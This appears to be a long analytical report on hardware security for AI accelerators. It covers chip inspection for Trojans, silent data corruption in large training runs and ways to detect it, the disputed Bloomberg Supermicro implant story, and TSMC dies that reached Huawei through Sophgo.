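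These pictures also require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Commercial laboratory X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That resolution can reveal packaging problems but is much too coarse to tell one modern logic cell from another.

Electrical measurements may help check a package that contains several dies. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a circuit on one die that senses changes in the electrical properties of the shared power supply. In tests, it detected a Trojan and tampering with the interposer without a direct signal connection to the altered part. The method works with an FPGA's ordinary digital circuits, but nobody appears to have shown it on a package as large as Blackwell's. The buyer would also have to trust the die that does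 the measuring.

### From 28 nanometres to an AI accelerator

The Bochum chips were much smaller and simpler than a GPU. No comparable public test seems to exist for chips made at 4 nanometres or below, which includes Blackwell and Rubin. Electron microscopes can resolve details of a few nanometres, so photographing such a chip should be possible. It is not publicly known whether the cells in the design libraries for these chips look different enough to tell apart, though the foundries and their customers may know.

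Time is a more obvious problem, because the 28-nanometre pictures took 36 hours for slightly less than 1 mm². At that speed, one 800 mm² Blackwell die would take one microscope about 3.4 years, and each GPU has two dies. Smaller circuits would probably need more magnification and therefore more time. A laboratory could use several microscopes or faster ones. It could also examine only the circuits that matter most for security, such as those that check privileges or handle keys, but an attacker who knew this would try to put the change elsewhere.

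False alarms also increase with the size of the chip. The 2026 method flagged about 62 untouched cells per million at 28 nanometres. A die with a billion cells would produce about 62,000 false alarms at that rate. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about a month of full-time work to check them all, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a chip that goes into thousands of servers.

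Later chips may also be harder to inspect from the back. TSMC's A16 process moves the power wiring from the top of the chip to the underside, and heise online's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* reports that Nvidia will be the first to use it. The likely product is Feynman, Rubin's successor, which TrendForce expects in 2028. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) warns that the metal on the underside blocks the access engineers rely on to find faults. An inspector who doesn't need the chip to keep working, as those engineers do, can strip the metal away. But this adds steps to the process, and the Bochum team's results don't show how well the cells would survive them.

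Stacked dies take more work to inspect because an inspector has to separate them without damaging the layers of interest, then prepare and photograph each one, including the 104 in a Rubin package's memory stacks. Only the memory makers have layout files to compare with the pictures of the memory dies. Feynman is also due to use stacked dies, according to a DigiTimes report cited by TweakTown.

A data-centre operator has no layout files for its chips, and comparing GPUs of the same model would not reveal a change to the masks used to make all of them. The operator could pay a laboratory to reconstruct a netlist from the silicon, but would have no specification to check its millions or billions of gates against.

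Nvidia could give an independent laboratory a reduced file that lists only the type and position of each cell. The Bochum researchers published reduced and anonymised files with their pictures, and others have repeated the comparison. Even a reduced file would reveal much about a GPU's design, so Nvidia would have to trust the laboratory to keep it secret. The operator would have to trust that the file was the one Nvidia's engineers had approved, and that Nvidia had hidden nothing in it.

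## Faults without an attacker: the Blackwell mask change and silent data corruption

If an inspector finds a difference between a chip and its layout file, the cause may be an authorised correction, such as the mask change Nvidia made to Blackwell in 2024. A chip that matches its file exactly can still give wrong answers because of a defect, and companies that run large data centres regularly find defective chips that passed every factory test.

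### The Blackwell mask change

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and expected to start shipping it in the second quarter. In early August the press reported a delay of three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. At the end of that month Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, partly confirmed the reports. She wrote that Nvidia had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield", the share of manufactured parts that work (The Next Platform, 2024). Nvidia had already sent samples to customers, and Kress expected volume production to begin in the company's fourth quarter, which started in late October. Fortune (2024) counted this as the late end of Nvidia's earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year, so the length of the delay depends on which of Nvidia's schedules is used.

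Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the chip needed no functional changes, Quartz reported. In October he called the problem a design flaw and said it was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). He credited TSMC with helping to fix it and dismissed reports of tension between the companies.

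Nvidia has not published the cause of the flaw. According to Wccftech, early rumours attributed it to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* placed it in the processor die and reported that TSMC discovered it late. Both accounts could be partly right, because the top layers of a die have to fit the package around it. One explanation in the trade press was that the dies, the silicon bridges between them and the substrate expanded by different amounts when heated, which warped the package. If so, a new mask for the die could fix a problem that appears only after packaging.

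If that explanation is correct, the checks before tape-out were unlikely to find the flaw. Design rules are based on what a foundry has learned from earlier products, and Blackwell was the first large product to use CoWoS-L. A layout can follow every rule, match its netlist and compute correctly, and still be hard to manufacture.

The correction also means that the die has more than one legitimate version. An inspector who compared an early sample with the later layout would find a difference, and would need Nvidia's revision records to know that it was authorised. A hurried correction would also be a good opportunity to insert another change, though there is no sign that anyone did so here.

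### How a tested chip gives wrong answers

Low yield is easy to notice because factory tests reject the bad chips. Silent data corruption happens when a bad chip passes those tests and returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The software then keeps using that result.

According to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), some of these chips are defective when they leave the factory, while others have a weak spot that fails early in use. Chips also wear out as their transistors and wires age. These faults cause the same chip to keep making mistakes, unlike stray bit-flips from cosmic rays.

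Many such faults are timing errors. A signal has to pass through a series of gates and reach a storage element before the next clock tick. If a defect makes one gate slightly slow, the signal may still arrive in time under normal conditions. But if the voltage dips or the temperature changes, it can arrive too late, and the storage element records the wrong bit. This happens only with inputs that use the slow path, so the chip can do millions of calculations correctly and then get one wrong.

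A factory test would need both the right input and the right conditions to expose a fault. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google engineers, says factories generally consider more than a few minutes of testing per chip impractical. Testing on the day of manufacture also cannot catch a fault that develops months later.

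### From one bad core to one chip in a thousand

In 2021 engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files in a database to a single core of one processor. The software used a power function to calculate file sizes. For 1.1 to the power of 53, that core gave a whole-number result of 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. The software therefore treated some files as empty and never wrote them out. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of faulty processors.

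Google engineers published a similar account that year, *Cores that don't count*, which reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting, so the data came out as gibberish only when another machine decrypted it.

Training a large AI model makes the problem worse because thousands of chips exchange results at every step. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that hardware caused 78% of them. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both figures leave out undetected corruption.

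The best estimate of how many chips are affected comes from Google's data centres. Mitra and colleagues found that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed, by their estimate, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, and this rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. The true rates may be higher because Google's own tests also miss faults. Meta (2025) gives a similar figure, about one fault per thousand devices.

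If one accelerator in 1,000 is faulty and the faults are independent, a job on 16,000 accelerators will use 16 faulty ones on average. The chance that it uses none is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000011

or roughly one in ten million. Even at the lowest rate Google measured, the chance is below 1%. If the operator had already found and removed nine out of ten faulty chips, it would still be only about 20%.

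Google also added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators it knew to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one per chip every 45 days. A job using 16 such chips would produce a wrong output roughly every three days.

### What a faulty accelerator does to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same language model on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so two healthy servers produced identical results and any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

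Error rates varied widely between servers. In a comparison of the main blocks of the calculation, three servers made no errors, while on the worst one nearly 3% of the values in one type of block were wrong. Errors also came in bursts. One server ran without error for 450 training steps before its model began to diverge.

A model trained from scratch on the faulty servers had almost the same loss as one trained on healthy servers. Loss measures a model's prediction errors and is the figure engineers usually watch, so the training looked normal. But the model's internal numbers, called weights, drifted steadily away from the correct ones. The researchers also used the faulty servers to fine-tune an existing model for six question-answering tasks. Most results were about as accurate as those from a healthy server, but on two of the tasks, the model fine-tuned on one faulty server got no answers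 right.

These were real faults, which makes the results more convincing than those from a simulation. But the servers had already failed a test, so the sample includes only faults that the provider's tests can detect. Each model also ran entirely on one faulty server, whereas in a large job most of the chips would be healthy.

Tyagi and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated faults in the H100's design and replayed the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of normal quality on the standard measure. Some models that scored normally on that measure did worse on language tests.

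Engineers often look for faults by checking for NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result, but this catches few faults directly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations of a data-centre GPU, only about 1% of corrupted values were NaN or infinity. About half were zero, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking numbers.

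### Screening chips in service

Meta runs tests throughout a chip's working life. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers them all every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds or seconds alongside normal work and covers the machines within days. Hardware Sentinel checks software errors for suspicious patterns, which needs no test time, and Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%.

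Google's figures for one server platform also show that testing missed more than half of the defective machines. Tests before the machines entered service found 12%, and later tests found another 29%. Analysis of crashes and other warning signs found 49%, and checks built into applications found the remaining 10%.

A fault can be hard to locate even after it has disrupted a job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent corruption faults in ByteDance's data centres. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines.

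When other tests fail, ByteDance replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. In one example, engineers divide 24 machines into six groups and note which group fails. They then divide the machines differently and replay the job, and only one machine belongs to both failing groups.

### Repeating the calculation

The most direct check is to do every calculation twice on different chips and compare the results. This doubles the cost, and doing it three times, so that two matching results can show which one is wrong, triples it. Few companies would pay that for a training run that already uses 16,000 GPUs.

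Ma and colleagues suggest repeating only a sample of the work. Large jobs usually run many copies of a model, each on different data. One extra copy could repeat the work of a different regular copy at each step. With 100 regular copies, this would add about 1% to the computing required, but each copy would be checked only once every 100 steps.

Google repeats only the training steps that look suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google replayed about 0.25% of the steps in that model's training and that 6% of the replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. Google could locate a faulty chip within minutes by comparing intermediate results from each chip, whereas earlier runs had sometimes needed many hours. But replaying only suspicious steps can't catch errors that leave the monitored figures looking normal, as many did in Ma and colleagues'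 experiment.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) likewise recompute the latest step when an update looks harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) always repeat one part of the calculation they found especially sensitive to errors, and monitor the rest. This slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76% on two small models.

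### Checksums on matrix products

There is a cheaper way to check a product of two matrices, the tables of numbers that accelerators multiply, than to repeat the multiplication. Suppose the chip multiplies matrices *A* and *B* to get *C*. For any list of numbers *w*,

*C* × *w* = *A* × (*B* × *w*)

If *w* contains only ones, the left side gives the sum of each row of *C*. Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The right side gives the same two numbers without using *C*. If a fault turns the 22 into 23, the first row adds up to 42 and the check fails.

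For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the check needs less than 0.1% as much arithmetic as the multiplication, although moving the extra data also takes time. The main difficulty is that computers round most fractions, so the two sides rarely agree exactly even on a fault-free chip, and engineers have to decide how large a difference to accept.

The usual formula for this tolerance works only if the number of products in each sum times the number format's rounding error is at most 0.01. For 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but 32 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. When Ma and colleagues tried the method with 32-bit numbers, it frequently detected errors on only one of the faulty servers. With bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy servers. They suspect that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance or occurred outside the matrix products.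 The checks also reduced the load on the chips, which may have prevented some faults from appearing.

Models that compute with whole numbers avoid the rounding problem. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes exact checksums for these models. The checksums identify which chip made the error, where the wrong value is and how large the error is. Because the checksums are exact, a false alarm can come only from a fault in the checking itself.

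### Which checks would also catch sabotage

Screening, like factory tests, would probably miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. An attacker who knew the tests could also make sure they didn't activate the Trojan.

Repeating a calculation on a second chip would expose a change made to only one of the chips, but not a change to the masks, which would affect both. An operator could instead compare an Nvidia GPU with a Google TPU, but their results may differ slightly even when neither is faulty, because different designs may round differently.

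Checksums are more promising because they can reveal an error that every chip makes, by testing the answer against a mathematical rule. An attacker who knows that *w* contains only ones can still defeat the check by adding 1 to one value and subtracting 1 from another in the same row. The operator can prevent this by choosing *w* at random after the chip has returned its answer. If *w* is a random list of zeros and ones and the arithmetic is exact, each try catches a wrong product at least half the time. The chance that twenty tries all miss it is less than one in a million. The operator must run this check on hardware that the attacker has not altered.

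All three methods check for wrong results, but a Trojan can work without producing any. The A2 circuit gives an attacker control of the processor without making its arithmetic wrong, and other Trojans leak keys.

### Defect, design error or sabotage?

Engineers can narrow down the cause of a wrong result by first running the same input on other chips of the same model. If only one chip fails, the likely cause is a defect, though someone could have altered that chip alone. If they all fail, engineers can run the input in a simulation of the RTL code. If the simulation gives the same wrong answer, the fault is probably in the design. If it gives the correct answer, the fault probably came from a later step, such as a change to the layout or masks. These tests can show where the error entered but not whether anyone intended it.

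Most companies don't trace faults that far. Google sends less than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for detailed analysis, because replacing a chip is cheaper than finding the cause of its fault. The makers could not reproduce the fault for 36% of these chips, and another 7% were damaged in transit. Google sends the chips it considers most worth investigating, so makers might be able to explain a different share of all its faulty chips.

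Frequent accidental faults could therefore hide a rare deliberate one. The evidence that such faults are common is strong, since Google and Meta found similar rates. The evidence that many go unexplained is reasonably good but comes mainly from one company. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such faults to hide sabotage, and Mitra and colleagues do not discuss the possibility, so this is an inference about what an attacker could do.

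Accidental faults also hide some attacks better than others. A saboteur who altered a few chips could hope that the operator would replace them. A change to a mask would be harder to pass off as a defect, because the replacement chip would fail on the same input. Random errors are a poor way to ruin a model, since most of the simulated training runs survived them. A saboteur would probably need to corrupt particular values at particular moments, and investigators might recognise that pattern if the operator had kept the faulty chips and a record of their errors.

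## Tampering during server assembly: the Supermicro allegation

The best-known allegation of tampering with server hardware appeared on 4 October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards during manufacture. Supermicro is a Californian company that now also builds AI servers around Nvidia GPUs, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The company and its customers denied the report, and nobody has publicly shown a tampered board that a laboratory could examine.

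### What Bloomberg reported

The alleged target was the motherboard, the main circuit board that carries a server's processor, memory and supporting chips. According to the claim, which Weaver (2018) summarised in *The China SuperMicro Hack* on the day it appeared, Chinese intelligence bribed, threatened or persuaded at least four subcontracted factories in China to change Supermicro's board design. The altered boards reportedly carried an extra chip, smaller than a grain of rice, that gave outsiders hidden access to the server.

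Bloomberg said almost 30 companies were affected but named only Apple and Amazon. It claimed that Apple found the chips in 2015 and told the FBI. It also claimed that Amazon found them when it bought Elemental, a video-compression company that used Supermicro boards, and later in a data centre in Beijing.

Bloomberg attributed all this to 17 anonymous sources in the US government and the companies, and said it had conducted more than 100 interviews over more than a year. One named expert, Joe Fitzpatrick, had only explained to the reporters how such an attack might work. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) recounts that he later said the published scenario "didn't make sense" and closely matched his own hypothetical examples. Someone may therefore have mistaken a hypothetical attack for a real one, though Fitzpatrick could not know what the anonymous sources had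 said.

Five days later Bloomberg published a second report, about a telecommunications company. This one had a named source, the security expert Yossi Appleboum, who provided documents and analysis. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, responded that nobody had shown the company a motherboard with an unauthorised chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro*.

### The denials

Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips in any server or contacted the FBI about such a matter, and that it was under no gag order. Its best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver (software that operates a piece of hardware) on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said staff had searched emails and the company's data-centre, financial and shipping records, according to Data Center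 Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*.

According to AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, the one outside security assessment that Amazon commissioned before it bought Elemental identified no altered hardware. Amazon also denied finding any in its data centres. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips and that no customer had reported any.

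Bloomberg reported that Apple and Amazon had discovered the implanted chips. Both companies would know whether they had, so their denials are strong evidence against that claim. The denials are much weaker evidence that every board was free of implants, because a company can honestly deny knowing about an implant it failed to notice. Apple's routine inspections, as it described them, dealt mainly with vulnerabilities, firmware and software, and could miss an extra part on a board.

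The security agencies mostly backed the companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) each said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, though this did not mean they had examined any servers. At a Senate hearing the following week, the homeland security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, said her department had no evidence for the story. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) said government investigators had so far found nothing to support it. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators to "be careful what you read" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’*.

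Bruce Sewell, Apple's recently retired general counsel, had privately asked the FBI about the allegation the year before. According to *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials* (Faulconbridge and Menn, 2018), he said the bureau's top lawyer called back after 24 hours to say nobody there knew what the story was about.

### The audit

Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards. In December Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had found no malicious hardware in a "representative sample". The sample included the type of board pictured in the article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer boards. Menn reports in *Super Micro audit found no malicious chips in motherboards* that a person familiar with the work identified the firm as Nardello & Co and said it had also checked software and design files.

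Fortune (2018) noted that Supermicro did not release the audit report, though customers could ask for details. Supermicro's letter does not give the number of boards tested, which matters if only some were altered. Apple said it had kept data from Topsy, a company it owned, on about 2,000 Supermicro servers. If 1% of those servers had carried an implant, an inspector would have needed to check about 280 at random to be 95% sure of including one, but only one server if all had been altered. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence against a change to the standard design and weaker evidence against a change aimed at a few customers. Supermicro also chose and paid the auditor.

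Bloomberg had no comment on the audit. In October it had said, "We stand by our story and are confident in our reporting and sources." By then, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post had all put resources into confirming the report and found nothing, according to the Post's media critic, quoted in *Bloomberg needs to explain the reporting in its hacking story* (Roush, 2018).

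### The 2021 follow-up and later events

In February 2021 the same two journalists reported that the 2018 story was part of a longer history. They alleged that the US Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010, that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012, and that Intel had suffered a related incident in 2014. According to DatacenterDynamics, their named sources included a former chief information officer of NASA and technology executives who said the FBI had briefed them.

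Only some of these incidents involve an added chip. Bloomberg attributed the Defense Department case to code hidden in the chips that start a server, and the Intel case to malware from a supplier's update site. Proving that code was altered takes different evidence from proving that a component was added, so proof of one incident would not prove the others.

Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a concern, which Supermicro could not verify but acted on anyway. It also quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the alleged incident had occurred. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) reports the security researcher Matt Tait's objection that third- and fourth-hand sources were too weak for a claim this large. Bloomberg neither repeated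 its evidence against Apple and Amazon nor retracted the original article. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2023) pointed out that nobody had yet found such a chip, and no later discovery appears to have changed this.

In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people, including Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, over servers sent to China in breach of export rules (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw denies the charges, and his trial is due in March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The case concerns where servers went, and nothing in the charges supports the claim that anyone altered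 a board.

### Why a server board is a plausible target

Most servers contain a small second computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely. It has to work even when the main processor does not, so it runs its own firmware from its own memory chip. Anyone who controls that firmware has much the same power as a person standing at the machine, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove their access.

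In an AI server, an intruder at this level might be able to reach the model or the data it processes. The intruder could also replace the software that sets up the processor's privilege protections.

Weaver considered the alleged method plausible because a board holds many small, anonymous-looking parts, and he thought a rogue memory chip could pass for one of them. Supermicro replied that an outsider would lack the detailed knowledge of the board's wiring needed to add a working device, according to SecurityWeek. This is a weak defence, because the alleged attack involved subcontractors, and a chip that interferes with one memory needs very few connections. Patrick Kennedy, who writes about servers, raised the more damaging objection that several technical details in Bloomberg's account were impossible or nonsensical, as CJR's *Pressure increases on Bloomberg to verify its China hack story*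 (2018) reports. Weaver and Kennedy could both be right, since this kind of attack may be feasible even if Bloomberg described it badly.

The server assembler, its contractors, parts distributors, freight companies and installers all have a chance to tamper with a board before it reaches a rack, and repair workshops may handle it years later. Supermicro says it keeps its own employees at its contractors' sites, inspects boards there and gives no single contractor unrestricted access to the whole design. Restricting access to the design makes sabotage harder, but a contractor who notices an odd part may then not know whether it belongs.

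Instead of adding a part, an attacker could change the contents of the existing firmware memory, which leaves the board looking the same. Signed firmware and signed measurements of it can make such a change harder to hide, but only if the chip doing the checking is sound. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, doubted Bloomberg's account partly because there are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor.

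### How much the silence proves

Weaver expected independent confirmation within a few weeks, because only one company needed to give one altered server to a security firm. No company had done so by the end of November, and Schneier argued that a photograph would already have appeared if someone had really added chips to boards on a large scale. Pixel Envy's *Other News Organizations Have Tried But Are Not Able to Corroborate* quotes George Stathakopoulos, Apple's head of information security, who made a similar point when he said that "hardware leaves behind a good trail of evidence".

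If each of 30 affected companies had only a 10% chance of letting a board, a photograph or a laboratory report become public, the chance that none of them did would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The 10% is a guess, and the calculation treats the companies as independent. A US government order could have silenced many of them together, although Apple denied being under one.

This silence is more informative than the lack of confirmed factory Trojans in chips, because after October 2018 many companies had a strong reason to inspect their Supermicro boards and could do so without an electron microscope. The claim about Apple and Amazon is therefore probably wrong. A smaller operation against a few customers remains possible, but Bloomberg has not published evidence that others could check.

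### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. The blasts killed at least a dozen people, including two children, and injured more than 2,000. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Two months later Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

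The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a Hungarian company, BAC Consulting, had made them under licence. According to press reports, BAC was a front for Israeli intelligence, and the explosive was inside the battery packs. Hezbollah reportedly put some of the pagers through security scanners beforehand and found nothing.

This confirms that a hostile supplier can deliver thousands of altered devices and keep the secret for months. But the attackers made the pagers themselves, whereas the spies in Bloomberg's account had to get past an honest manufacturer. Comparing a pager with its maker's design files would not have helped Hezbollah, since whoever supplied the files could have left the explosive out or listed it as part of a battery. Checking a chip against a malicious designer's files presents the same difficulty.

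The two cases also differ in purpose. The pagers were meant to injure people, so the attack was obvious as soon as it succeeded, and it left wreckage and unexploded devices to examine. A spying implant is useful only while nobody notices it. The pager attack makes the tampering Bloomberg alleged somewhat easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that the tampering happened.

### What would settle such a claim

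An unfamiliar part on a board does not by itself confirm tampering, because manufacturers often substitute an equivalent component when one runs short and may add a part to correct a fault. Only the revision records can show whether somebody authorised the difference, as with Blackwell's changed mask.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Why a buyer of AI servers may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The board, with a record of everyone who has held it | Nobody added the part after delivery | Faulty boards often go back to the supplier |
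| Photographs and X-ray images from independent laboratories | Which parts and connections are present | Inspection takes an expensive server out of use |
| Design files and a parts list for that exact revision | Whether the part belongs there | The server maker or Nvidia keeps them secret |
| The data stored in the suspicious part, and tests of its effect | What the part does | The buyer has no reference copy or source code |
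| Records of network traffic | Whether the server contacted an outsider | An inactive implant sends nothing, and operators delete old records |

In the Supermicro case, the public has seen none of these. One of the engineers involved in Apple's investigation said that Apple had received no board, chip or email to examine, according to Gizmodo Australia.

Refuting a claim is harder, because no inspection can prove that no altered board exists. An accuser can make the claim testable by giving the board model, the production period and the position of the added part. Several laboratories could then examine boards from that period, and if they found no added part, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Bloomberg named companies and years but did not identify a board that others could check.

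A label also doesn't reliably identify a server. Fox News reports that prosecutors in the 2026 export case allege the defendants prepared thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. An investigator would need to match a board to the manufacturer's records using identifiers that are harder to move, such as those stored in its chips.

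The largest cloud companies are better placed than most buyers to detect tampering. Amazon, for example, designs some of its own servers, so it can compare the boards it receives with its design files. A company that buys finished Nvidia systems usually has no such files, and one that rents computing time never sees the board. A buyer could ask the server maker to deposit the design files and parts list with an independent laboratory, and could keep a few boards from each delivery untouched. This would be expensive for AI servers, but if someone later alleged tampering, the laboratory could compare an untouched board with the design files and parts list.

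## Dies made for an undisclosed customer: TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The same dies later turned up in AI processors from Huawei, which US rules forbade TSMC to supply. TSMC was deceived about who the customer was, but nobody has suggested that anyone altered the dies.

### From the 2020 ban to the teardowns

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs a line of AI processors called Ascend. TSMC made the first of them, the Ascend 910. In 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips made abroad with American tools or software, which practically every advanced foundry uses. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

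In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. A laboratory can recognise a foundry's work without the design files, because transistor dimensions and wiring layers differ between manufacturing processes, but it needs the foundry's records to find out who ordered the die. Reuters reported that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered, and that TSMC had notified the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to other Chinese customers too.

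Sophgo, an affiliate of the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, said that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the match. Engineers design a processor's package, circuit board and software around its main compute die, so Huawei could not easily have used a die designed by someone else for another product. More likely, Huawei's engineers designed it or at least had the specification early. The public evidence doesn't show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, and an intermediary may have been involved. Huawei's statement could be true in a narrow sense if Sophgo placed every order. The US government put Sophgo on its Entity List, an export blacklist, in January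 2025.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to this design. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million in a 2026 letter. These estimates imply a price of about $170 per die. The order would have been about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue for those two years, so its size alone would not have attracted much attention.

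TechInsights examined the newer Ascend 910C in October 2025. It found that TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix had made the critical components, according to an earlier letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). TSMC responded that the die appeared to be the one from 2024, which it no longer made. Huawei was therefore probably using up a stockpile. Each 910C contains two of these dies, so three million dies would make at most 1.5 million processors.

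### The investigation

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more. A company can owe a civil penalty under American export law even if a customer lied to it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has not announced a penalty against TSMC. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists several settlements between July 2025 and early December 2026, but none with TSMC. In a 2025 letter, the House committee praised the department for holding TSMC accountable, but in an August 2026 letter it still called the $1 billion penalty "potential".

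Two of the settlements suggest the range of possible penalties. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid $252 million for illegal exports worth $126 million, which BIS described as the legal maximum of twice the transaction value. The German company Bosch reported its own shipments to Huawei and paid half their value. For $500 million of wafers, the same ratios would give penalties of $1 billion and $250 million. The first matches the figure Reuters reported, though nobody has confirmed how officials arrived at it.

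### What a layout reveals about use

TSMC had the complete layout of the die, which raises the question of whether it should have recognised a Huawei processor.

A foundry that examines a chip's layout can learn a lot about what the chip is for. The die's area and manufacturing process give a good estimate of the number of transistors. Connections to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) form a distinctive pattern along the edge of the die, because the memory follows an industry standard. Thousands of copies of the same arithmetic block suggest an AI or graphics processor, and many fast links suggest a chip meant to work in large groups. A die with all these features is probably a data-centre accelerator.

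It is harder to tell whether the chip exceeds the legal performance limits. US rules use a measure called total processing performance, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines as twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the rate is in trillions per second:

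total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

Suppose a foundry counts 100,000 multiply-accumulate units for 16-bit numbers. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, they perform 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second, so the chip's total processing performance is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the thresholds for the strictest controls. If the customer says the chip will run at 1.2 billion cycles per second, the figure falls to 3,840. An engineer can estimate the highest possible speed from the layout, but can't tell what speed the customer will choose or how many units it will switch off.

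The layout contains even less information about the buyer. The same file could come from Sophgo or Huawei, and the same die could end up in a university's server or a military one. Sophgo sold AI chips of its own, so an order from it for an accelerator was plausible. The foundry also can't tell from one die how many dies will go into each package or how many packages into each system.

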